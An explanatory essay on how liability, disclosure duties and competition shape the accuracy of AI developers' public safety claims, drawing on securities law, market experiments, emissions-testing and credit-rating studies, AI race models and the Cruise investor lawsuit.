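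SEC rules that took effect on July 1, 2024 made the safe harbor unavailable to SPACs, including for forecasts about the company they plan to buy (Cooley, 2024). If the merger involves a registered sale of shares, the target company also becomes liable under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The rules also require more information about the projections.

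The SPAC market had already collapsed when the rules took effect, so a simple comparison of forecasts before and after would be a poor test of whether liability improves accuracy. The SEC counted 613 new SPACs in 2021, 86 in 2022 and 31 in 2023. The sponsors and companies that remained were probably quite different from those of 2021.

The finance scholar Yuchi Yao tried to get around this with a simulation, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). He modeled American companies' attempts to go public between 2010 and mid-2023, then gave SPAC mergers the same liability for forecasts as IPOs. In the model, forecasts help expert investors examine a company but lead less expert ones to take hopeful scenarios too literally. The change prevents 115 weak mergers, on which less expert investors would have lost about $50 million per merger, or $5.75 billion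 in total. It also reduces the value of late-stage private companies by $9.8 billion, because they find it harder to raise money, so the net cost is about $4 billion.

Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and come from data that end before the rules took effect. They also don't measure whether the forecasts that companies still publish are more accurate. But Yao suggests an alternative that is useful for AI, which is to keep the forecasts and have regulators require clearer assumptions, a downside scenario and a standard way of presenting uncertainty. A report on an AI model that gave the developer's estimates both with its safeguards working and with them failing would be harder to misread than one with a single reassuring figure.

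The SEC may change the rules again before anyone has measured the effect of the current ones. EIN Presswire's *Quarterly SEC Round-Up* (2026) reports that SEC staff are working on proposals about how companies go public, including through SPAC mergers. Atkins also wants to limit shareholder suits, but A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) notes that as of late November the SEC had not proposed any meaningful litigation reform.

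### A laboratory market with a ban on lying

Real markets rarely change one rule at a time. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999), in *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*, could do so because they ran their own market. Sellers knew the quality of each asset they offered, while buyers knew only how common each quality was. The experimenters compared three rules:

- Sellers could say nothing.
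- Sellers could announce any set of possible qualities, true or false. Economists call this cheap talk.
- Sellers could announce any set that included the true quality. This was the anti-fraud rule.

When sellers can't communicate, buyers can't recognize a good asset, so they won't pay much for one. Some owners of good assets then keep them, even when a buyer would value the asset more. Economists call this adverse selection, and both kinds of communication reduced the losses from it. Under cheap talk, however, sellers often exaggerated and buyers often believed them. More worthwhile trades took place, but at the expense of buyers, who overpaid. The anti-fraud rule reduced the losses further and ended the transfer of money from buyers to sellers.

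The anti-fraud rule still allowed a seller of a poor asset to announce "poor or good", but a wary buyer would assume the asset was poor, as buyers do in Milgrom's account of vague sellers.

This is encouraging for false-statement penalties, but the experiment gave the rule two advantages it wouldn't have in AI. The experimenters knew each asset's true quality and could prevent every lie, whereas a regulator may never learn a model's true risk. Each asset's quality also came from a fixed list, but AI developers can describe risk with words such as "low", which have no agreed limits. A regulator could copy the fixed list by making developers choose from published probability bands, such as 0.1 to 1 percent a year.

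Reputation can't easily replace enforcement here. In a later market experiment, Villeval and her co-author distinguish lies that the outcome exposes from lies that the speaker can still deny afterwards. People with a reputation to protect switched from lies that would be exposed to lies they could deny. Most false claims about catastrophic risk are deniable, because a developer can blame a disaster on bad luck.

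### Lawsuits and managers who believe their own forecasts

*Managerial reporting, overoptimism, and litigation risk* (Laux and Stocken, 2012) shows that heavier damages can fail to make people more careful about what they claim if they are too optimistic. In its mathematical model, an entrepreneur has private information about his company and can misreport it. He pays any damages himself, and he is more optimistic about the company than investors are. Higher expected penalties sometimes make him more cautious, but they can also make him misreport more, depending on factors that include how overoptimistic he is and how well the legal system works.

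An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A project will be worth $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The entrepreneur has seen a bad test result and has to sell the project. If he reports the result, investors will pay $30 million. If he falsely reports a good one, they will put the chance of success at 60 percent, even after allowing for some exaggeration. They also expect to collect damages, D, from him if the project fails, so they will pay $60 million plus 0.4 × D.

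A realistic entrepreneur accepts that the bad result leaves only a 30 percent chance of success, so he expects to pay 0.7 × D in damages. Compared with telling the truth, lying gains him

60 + 0.4D − 0.7D − 30 = 30 − 0.3D (in millions of dollars)

An overoptimistic entrepreneur thinks the bad result was a fluke and that success is still 80 percent likely. He expects to pay only 0.2D, so he thinks lying gains him 30 + 0.2D.

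| Damages if the project fails | Expected gain from lying, realistic entrepreneur | Expected gain from lying, overoptimistic entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $30 million |
| $50 million | $15 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | Nothing | $50 million |

Damages deter the realistic entrepreneur but encourage the overoptimistic one, because they work like insurance for investors, who pay more for this protection than he expects the damages to cost him. If half of the damages went on legal fees, investors would pay only 0.2 × D for the protection. This would equal the cost he expects, so damages would neither encourage nor deter him. If investors received less than half of the damages, higher damages would deter him too.

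The overoptimistic entrepreneur still knows that he is hiding a bad result, unlike an honestly overconfident developer. He is perhaps more common than an outright fraud. People who are convinced that their model is safe may leave out an alarming test result because they think the test must have been faulty.

The insurance effect is probably weaker for AI developers. A business customer might pay more for a model if it expects compensation when the model fails, but many victims of a large incident would never have bought anything from the developer, so the possibility of paying them doesn't increase its sales. But overoptimism would weaken liability in a simpler way, by making the developer underestimate its expected cost. If an incident would cost the developer $10 billion and its real chance is 1 percent, the expected cost is $100 million. A developer that puts the chance at 0.01 percent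 will treat it as $1 million.

A law's wording also affects how it treats companies that believe their own claims. The 1995 safe harbor protects a sincere forecast even if the company hardly checked it. The exception in California's SB 53 is narrower because the statement must also have been reasonable, but SB 53's fines are far smaller than the sums at stake in a securities suit.

### From profits to rare disasters

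Listed American companies report their profits every quarter, although the SEC proposed in May 2026 letting them report twice a year, according to A&O Shearman. Even twice-yearly reports would give ten results in five years, and auditors would check the annual figures against shared accounting rules. Developers' forecasts of benchmark scores or everyday misbehavior could build up a record almost as quickly, but their estimates of catastrophic risk could go unchecked for decades, and there is no accounting standard for counting near misses. If Japanese managers remain optimistic even though everyone sees their results each year, developers should find it even easier to remain optimistic about the risk of disaster.

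Shareholders are also in a better position to sue than most victims of an AI incident. An investor who pays $50 for a share and sees it fall to $30 when the truth comes out has a loss that a court can estimate. Across ten million shares, the loss is $200 million, which gives lawyers a good reason to take the case. The investors can argue that the false statement caused their loss because it raised the price they paid. A developer that sells shares to the public will face the same kind of suit over what it tells investors. But someone who falls ill in an engineered pandemic will probably never have read a model report, so they would find it harder to argue that a false statement in it caused their illness.

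Liability for AI incidents will therefore probably do less to correct the wording of safety claims than shareholder suits do to correct forecasts. Shareholder suits also make companies say less, and that effect may carry over more fully, since any plaintiff can use a candid document, whether or not the victim relied on it. Developers can't stay silent when the law requires a model report, but they can become less precise, as the sued companies did.

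## How competition between developers changes the comparison

A developer that reports its model's dangers candidly may lose customers to a rival that says less about its own. The running example valued an optimistic claim at B = $200 million but left out what rivals might do.

### What a close rival does to the numbers

Suppose an optimistic safety claim brings a model's release forward by a month, and the model earns $200 million a month. If no rival is close, a month's delay costs the developer that month's sales. If a rival launches during that month, signs up the same customers and keeps them for four more months, the delay costs five months of sales, or $1 billion. The rival makes the optimistic claim worth five times as much to the developer, even though the model is equally safe in both cases.

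| What would cancel the gain | B = $200 million | B = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| False-statement penalty, if the chance of exposure is one in ten | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of exposure, if the penalty is $2 billion | One in ten | One in two |
| Chance of exposure, if the penalty is $600 million (the EU maximum on a $20 billion turnover) | One in three | None is high enough |
| Number of maximum fines under California's SB 53, if exposure is certain | 200 | 1,000 |
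| Rise in the chance of an incident that takes all $50 billion of the developer's assets | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Extra damages for misleading people, if the chance of an incident is 0.5 percent either way | $40 billion | $200 billion |

The last two rows apply to incident liability. With a close rival, the wording of a model report would have to cause one extra ruinous incident in every fifty releases before liability made candour more profitable. If the wording changed only the damages, a court would have to add $200 billion, four times what the developer owns. The second row applies to a disclosure duty, which has no payment of its own. If the penalty stayed at $2 billion, the duty would have to raise the chance of exposure from one in ten to one in two.

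Competition also makes later payments count for less. Suppose a developer expects a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and its owners won't care what it owes once it fails. Damages due in five years then count for 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, as much as damages due today. If fierce competition raises the yearly chance of failure to 20 percent, they count for only 33 percent as much. An incident that would cost the developer $50 billion then counts as about $16 billion, so an optimistic claim would have to raise the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points, instead of 2, before liability deterred it. A fine due within a year would keep at least 80 percent of its weight, and a duty due on release day would keep all of it.

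Competition can also lower B if customers or insurers reward a developer whose claims they can trust. If a candid report won $300 million in contracts from cautious buyers, B would fall from $1 billion to $700 million. This effect depends largely on who would suffer the harm. A business wants to know whether an AI agent will delete its files, so developers may compete to give it reliable figures. The same business loses little if the model helps a stranger build a weapon, so it has little reason to pay extra for an honest estimate of that risk. An insurer that had to pay the stranger's victims would want that estimate, but insurers have been excluding AI damage from their policies. Competition may therefore improve claims about risks to customers while making claims about risks to everyone else more optimistic.

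### A race in which caution costs speed

Competition can affect how safe a model is as well as the claims about it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyze a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

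A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when s × e is greater than Δ, so the leader protects its position by choosing

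s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader takes only 30 percent of the possible precautions, and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford 60 percent.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with maximum enmity and μ = 2. At this value of μ, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

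| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because it narrows the average gap between the top two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. More information also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut its precautions.

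Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Sharing information about capabilities can also reduce the risk when enmity is low and precautions matter more than capability. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, sharing lowers the chance of disaster from 78 percent to 67 percent.

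The model contains no safety claims, and everyone in it knows how risky the winner is. Still, a team that has cut its precautions to stay ahead has more risk to report and more to gain from hiding it. The result about information also suggests a possible problem with disclosure duties, because a law that makes developers publish their capabilities could move them toward the bottom row of the table, where each knows exactly how close the others are.

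That danger is probably small for models already on sale, since rivals can test those themselves within days. It is larger for unreleased models and for forecasts of when a company will reach the next level of capability. A regulator could ask for that information without publishing it, as California does with assessments of internal use and the EU does with forecast dates. Details about safeguards and failed safety tests reveal less about who is ahead, so publishing them is safer. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach agreements, and outsiders can't check a confidential forecast.

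### What emissions testers and credit raters did

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages conduct. A garage that illegally passes a polluting car keeps a customer who may bring it years of repair work. The state also sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010.

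Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Cheating is the most likely explanation for a higher pass rate, though the rate alone doesn't prove it. Some facilities tested only the vehicles of their own police department, university or utility, so they had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals nearby.

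The other comparison uses a difference in the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before testing it, but this also resets several readiness indicators, which are set again only after a good deal of driving. The rules allowed two unset indicators for cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so erasing the codes to pass was harder with newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on that of the newer ones.

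The study's most useful result for AI is that a test with less room for manipulation seems to have removed the effect of competition. Owners of the newer cars given this test wanted to pass just as much, and the garages had just as many rivals. A disclosure duty that fixed the tests, the settings and the number of attempts could have a similar effect on model reports. But a duty to summarize whatever tests the developer chose would leave the developer as much room for manipulation as mechanics had with older cars.

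The garages were judging other people's cars, whereas a developer mostly judges its own product, so carmakers are a closer comparison in that respect. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars available to buyers. They used emissions data more reliable than laboratory tests, because Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it behaved.

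Credit ratings resemble AI risk forecasts more closely than emissions tests do, because both concern rare events that may be years away. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to default. Investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate, but the company wants it to be high. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this market, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

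Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch gained more market share with those in which it gained less. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative about the prices investors would pay. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

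Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked whether accounting figures also predicted default less well in those industries and found that the figures did not. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reported no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Because the credit-rating evidence is disputed, the emissions study deserves more weight.

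If competition did lower the quality of ratings, it may have done so by making an agency's reputation worth less. An agency that disappoints a client loses revenue today but protects a reputation that will earn it money later, and a new rival reduces those later earnings. Developers that estimate catastrophic risk would face the same trade-off with even slower feedback, since a rating agency at least sees some of the companies it rates default every year.

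### When every rival has to report the same facts

The usual argument for a disclosure duty in a competitive market is that it keeps candid developers from losing customers to less candid rivals. In the running example, $200 million of the $1 billion gain comes from the month's sales, and the other $800 million comes from customers who would otherwise go to a rival and stay there. If every rival had to publish an equally candid report and each lost a month, those customers would have nowhere better to go. The gain would then be only $200 million, and the penalty needed at a one-in-ten chance of exposure would fall from $10 billion back to $2 billion.

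Incident liability can also apply equally to every developer, but it doesn't make rivals publish anything. A candid developer would still compete against optimistic reports on release day, and would have to wait for an incident to show that its own report was better. Disclosure therefore has an advantage over liability for claims about catastrophic risk.

The advantage depends on rivals actually being equally candid, as well as being required to be by law. If a rival can comply by writing "low", it keeps the $800 million.

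Some of the pressure returns if the law doesn't cover every developer. If developers outside the law could win a quarter of the departing customers, the optimistic claim would be worth $400 million ($200 million plus a quarter of $800 million). If they could win half, it would be worth $600 million.

SB 53 leaves a gap of this kind, because it requires less of frontier developers with revenue below $500 million and doesn't fine them. Few companies that small could take a quarter of a leading developer's customers, so the gap may matter little at first. But competition may tempt small companies most. In New York, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points at established garages and about 0.29 points at garages in their first year.

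In the same figures, the pass rate at a new garage with no rivals nearby was almost one percentage point lower than at an established one. New garages were more lenient only when they had more than about four rivals within 0.2 miles. An exemption for small developers is therefore riskiest in a crowded market, where lawmakers may also be most tempted to use it to help newcomers.

Differences between countries' rules are harder to eliminate. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But a developer competing for a contract in a third country may face a rival that sells nothing in Europe or California. Even within Europe, a company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice may give regulators information that is hard to compare with its rivals'.

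### How a weak minimum can lower safety

A rule can also make things worse by requiring too little. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that develop a product in turn. The first creates a general-purpose model, and the second adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added, and they share revenue that rises with the product's final safety.

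In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level and is split evenly. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.25², or about 0.19.

Now suppose the law requires the adapting company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The creator can leave all the safety work to its partner. It loses 0.005 in revenue because the product is slightly less safe, but saves 0.0625 in costs. Its partner barely breaks even, but still does better than if it abandoned the product. The law has reduced the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Safety falls by the same amount when Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue.

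If the law instead requires the creator to reach 0.5 and its partner to bring the product to 1, safety doubles. Each company also earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. Each would have liked to invest more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the law requires both to do so.

This model has no rival developers and no disclosure, so it can't predict what SB 53 will do. But it suggests that lawmakers should not put reporting duties only on the companies that build applications, because the developer could then leave the search for dangers to those companies. The state frontier laws avoid this mistake by regulating the developer.

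In the model, the rule backfires when the minimum is a little below what the companies would have done anyway. SB 53 loosely fits this more troubling case, because it requires less than leading developers were already publishing. A developer in a hurry could cut its report to the legal minimum and still truthfully say it complies. GPT-5.6's long system card shows no sign of this, but the temptation should grow as the gaps between releases get shorter.

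### Developers with little left to lose

Competition will push some developers into financial trouble. Ramakrishnan notes that a handful of AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A company that borrowed money for its share of that spending and then lost its customers to a rival could owe more than it can repay.

Suppose such a developer has $1 billion in assets and has to repay $1.5 billion next year. With a candid claim it releases its model late and earns $400 million. It can't repay its lenders, so its owners lose everything. With an optimistic claim it earns $1 billion more, repays the debt and has $900 million left. The optimistic claim also adds a 5 percent chance of an incident that causes $30 billion in damage. The owners then expect

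0.95 × $900 million = $855 million

from the optimistic claim and nothing from the candid one, so they choose optimism.

A developer with $50 billion in assets and no debt would weigh the same $1 billion gain against $1.5 billion in expected damages and choose candour. Higher damages would strengthen that choice, but they would not affect the struggling developer, because its owners would already lose everything in an incident. Economists call the struggling developer's choice gambling for resurrection. Its position is more extreme than being judgment-proof, because it would also fail if it took no risk.

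Liability can also make safety claims more optimistic. A developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit over one incident has less reason to worry about another, and more reason to hope that an early release will save it. Its claims could therefore be least trustworthy in the years between the incident and the final judgment.

The New York garages fit this account fairly well. Forty percent of new garages closed in their first year and another 34 percent in their second, and new garages reacted most strongly to nearby rivals. Bennett and colleagues point out that new garages were less likely to survive a fine, which could have made them more careful. But where rivals were close, the need for customers seems to have mattered more.

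A penalty for false statements works no better than damages if the company can't pay either one. A disclosure duty has a better chance of working because it takes effect before the company runs out of money. If customers can see test results that the developer couldn't choose or adjust, an optimistic summary will bring in less than $1 billion, whatever the developer's finances.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

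Frontier developers have made their safety policies depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may be less safe.

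The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release has already raised the risk to the public, which limits how much its own safeguards can still achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

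The race model partly supports both companies, because a leader that takes full precautions while a reckless team is close behind loses to that team. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's careless practices can spread by weakening other companies' incentives to act responsibly. These clauses make that easier, because if each developer may relax its standards when a rival does, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival it is reacting to would slow this decline but not prevent it.

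The clauses also affect how well a disclosure duty works. SB 53 makes large developers follow their published frameworks, so a developer that promised unconditionally to pause could break the law by continuing. If the promise depends on its lead over competitors, the developer can continue and still comply. The developer largely judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't check that judgment without knowing what several companies have yet to release. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps, because the announcement would be a safety claim that others could challenge.

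Competition can also weaken liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This encourages good practice as long as most developers maintain it. If competition leads all of them to test less, a victim will find it harder to show that any one of them was negligent.

Some developers have also released models without first publishing reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first release experimental, although the public could already use the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need a separate one. Neither company mentioned competition in its explanation, and outsiders cannot say how much it contributed.

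Both releases came before SB 53 and the European rules applied. SB 53 now requires a report by release day, but a developer could still argue either explanation. A company might call a public launch an experiment to use the law's exception for development and evaluation, though that argument gets weaker as more people use the model. The law's computation threshold gives developers less room to decide for themselves what counts as a frontier model, but OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1.

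## Rules that combine disclosure with liability

A developer under pressure from rivals can often satisfy a disclosure duty with a vague report. Careful wording is a weaker defence against liability, but liability has little effect on a developer that can't pay or that victims can't identify. Because the two rules fail in different circumstances, each might make up for the other's weaknesses. In the 1980s economists worked out when two such rules do this for safety precautions, and part of their reasoning also applies to safety claims.

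### Why economists recommend using both

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than regulators do, which favours liability because it lets developers choose the precautions. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and victims may never learn which model a criminal used. Both problems favour regulation, which applies before any harm occurs.

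Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. Each company knows how much harm, h, it could cause. It spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). Society wants the company to minimize x + p(x)·h. Under liability, the company instead minimizes

x + p(x) · r · min(h, A)

where r is the chance that victims sue and A is the company's assets. It takes too little care if victims sometimes don't sue or if the harm could exceed its assets. A regulator that can't see each company's h has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

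If both rules apply, every company meets the standard, and those that could cause the most harm may do more because they fear being sued. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But Shavell finds that liability works best alone if companies can always pay and victims always sue, and that adding liability to regulation achieves nothing if companies can pay very little or are rarely sued.

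Schmitz (2000) objects in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that this result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If only half of victims sue, for example, a court could correct for this by doubling the damages. Schmitz shows that if courts make such corrections and all companies have the same assets, combining the rules is never better than using the better one alone. If companies' assets differ, the combination can still be better, because the standard restrains companies too poor to be deterred by damages, while liability deters the rich ones.

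This second case fits AI developers well. In an invented example, four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing an incident. Two could cause $2 billion of harm and two could cause $8 billion. In each pair, one developer has $50 billion in assets and the other has $1 billion. Removing a share x of the risk costs $50 million × x², and victims always sue.

| Rule | $2 billion harm, rich | $8 billion harm, rich | $2 billion harm, poor | $8 billion harm, poor | Total cost above the ideal |
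|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal share of risk removed | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | None |
| Liability alone | 20% | 80% | 10% | 10% | $25 million |
| Best single standard alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | $18 million |
| Best standard with liability | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% | $12 million |

Nobody in these models makes a safety claim, and a duty to publish a report is much weaker than a safety standard. But the example can show the effect of a regulator relying on optimistic reports. Suppose all four developers report half of the harm they could cause. Without liability, the regulator then sets the standard at 25 percent, and the cost above the ideal rises from $18 million to about $30 million. With liability, it sets the standard at 20 percent, and the cost rises from $12 million to only $18 million. Liability doesn't make the reports more honest in this example, but it reduces the harm they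 cause. The rich developer with the most dangerous model still removes 80 percent of the risk, because it expects to pay for the harm it knows about, whatever it told the regulator.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't. If companies underestimate the danger, they respond too weakly to the threat of damages, and a standard can correct this. For example, a government institute that has tested several companies' models might know that a certain kind of safeguard usually fails. Regulation could then help correct honest overconfidence, which liability alone does little to reduce.

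### When nobody knows what a court will require

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which a journal published in 1990, give a different reason for using both rules. A company sued for negligence may not know in advance how much care the court will demand. It therefore minimizes

C(x) + H(x) · R(x)

where C is the cost of care, H is the expected harm and R is the chance that a court will find the company's care inadequate.

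Suppose a developer should ideally test its model for ten months. At that point, the expected harm is $60 million, and another month of testing would cost $10 million and reduce that harm by $10 million. The developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand any amount of testing from zero to 20 months, so after ten months it sees a 50 percent chance of losing in court. The reduction in harm would therefore save it only $5 million in expected damages. Another month would also lower its chance of losing by 5 percentage points, which would save it another $3 million. Because the extra month would save the developer $8 million but cost $10 million, it tests for less than ten months.

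With less uncertainty, the developer may test too much. If it expects a court to require between 8 and 12 months of testing, another month lowers its chance of losing by 25 percentage points. This is worth $15 million, so the developer keeps testing past ten months.

Now suppose that the law requires at least four months of testing. The developer assumes that no court will accept less, so it expects a court to demand between 4 and 20 months. After ten months, its chance of losing is 62.5 percent, and another month would lower that by 6.25 points. That month is now worth $6.25 million in reduced harm plus $3.75 million from the lower chance of losing. The total of $10 million equals the month's cost, so the developer tests for exactly ten months.

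Schmitz points out that in this model the regulator could require ten months of testing, which would leave no role for liability. This objection is strong if the regulator knows the ideal amount of testing. For frontier models it doesn't, so a modest minimum that leaves the rest to liability makes more sense. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the paper, found that the argument needs one further mild assumption. When a developer already tests too much, a legal minimum makes the excess worse.

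Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that companies can't predict what courts will require. The same is probably true of frontier AI. American frontier AI laws don't set a minimum amount of testing, but a developer's published framework could partly serve as one, because a court is unlikely to accept less than the developer promised. But a promise of "appropriate evaluations" wouldn't make it any easier to predict what a court will require.

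### Cruise's claims in court

The investor lawsuit *Shamoon v. GM* shows how a court can use a company's earlier safety claims. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives, alleging that the companies had exaggerated what the technology could do before the crash, and that Cruise afterwards told the press that the car had stopped on impact but hid the dragging.

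In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. In her opinion, published on FindLaw as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, she assumed that the investors' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. She rejected most of the complaints about the phrase "fully driverless", reasoning that investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. An earlier disclosure helped the company here, because one of her reasons was that Cruise's own safety report had described the remote operators who assisted the cars.

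The claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy was riskier for Cruise because an engineering society defines that term. The judge allowed legal claims over it to proceed against Cruise and two of its executives. Pao, Brien and Quinn conclude in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that adopting a technical term turns a company's vague boast into a statement that a court can test. OpenAI's claim that a model does not reach "Critical" resembles "Level 4" because "Critical" has a published definition. Its claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is closer to "fully driverless".

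The judge also considered what Cruise said after the crash. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, write that Cruise had to report what happened to state and federal regulators. They say the court compared this record with the company's public statements and found that the two differed enough for investors to allege both falsehood and intent. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) quotes the judge's view that Cruise and its cofounder had plausibly misdirected investors "to cover up the truth".

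According to the investors, an administrative ruling found that Cruise had also misled California's Department of Motor Vehicles by withholding information. A required report can expose a false public statement only if the report is accurate, so regulators need a way to check it.

The court dismissed the case against GM itself in early 2026. Paul, Weiss, the law firm that defended GM, explains in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) that the investors had conceded that each defendant was responsible only for its own statements. The remaining disputed statements came from Cruise's side. The investors were still pursuing the rest of the case in June, when they asked to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023). No court has decided whether Cruise committed fraud.

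Some of the practical advice that Pao and colleagues draw from the case would make safety claims less informative. They recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They also tell companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". But they advise companies to document the factual basis for every AI-related claim before making it, which could catch unsupported claims. A company that follows all of this advice would make fewer false statements, but it would also make fewer precise ones.

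### Safety claims as a defence, a promise and part of a share sale

A safety claim can also help the developer in court, as OpenAI's published safety scorecard may in the *Raine* suicide case. A scorecard that predates the lawsuit is better evidence of care than an explanation written afterwards, which gives developers a reason to test and publish the results.

The defence should carry weight only if the tests covered the harm in the lawsuit. A good score for refusing to help with weapons is little evidence of how a chatbot treats a suicidal user. The court may also need to know how the developer produced the score, because a rushed test can produce a good one. If courts accept scorecards without checking the test records, developers will benefit from publishing good scores whether or not the tests were demanding.

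A public promise may create a legal duty. Ramakrishnan argues that developers who promised governments that they would guard against dangerous model behaviour shouldn't be able to deny that they were responsible for doing so. He acknowledges that this would extend existing law, because an individual victim will rarely have relied on the promise. In his view, governments relied on it for the victims' benefit when they held back from regulating. If courts accepted this argument, broad reassurances would carry more legal risk, but developers could respond by making fewer commitments.

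A developer that sells shares to the public would face much greater liability for false safety claims in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors could sue over those claims without proving an intent to deceive, even if nobody has been injured. Suppose a developer raises $30 billion and its shares fall by a fifth when a false safety claim in the prospectus is exposed. Investors could seek up to $6 billion. With a one in ten chance of exposure, the expected cost is $600 million, three times the $200 million gain in the running example.

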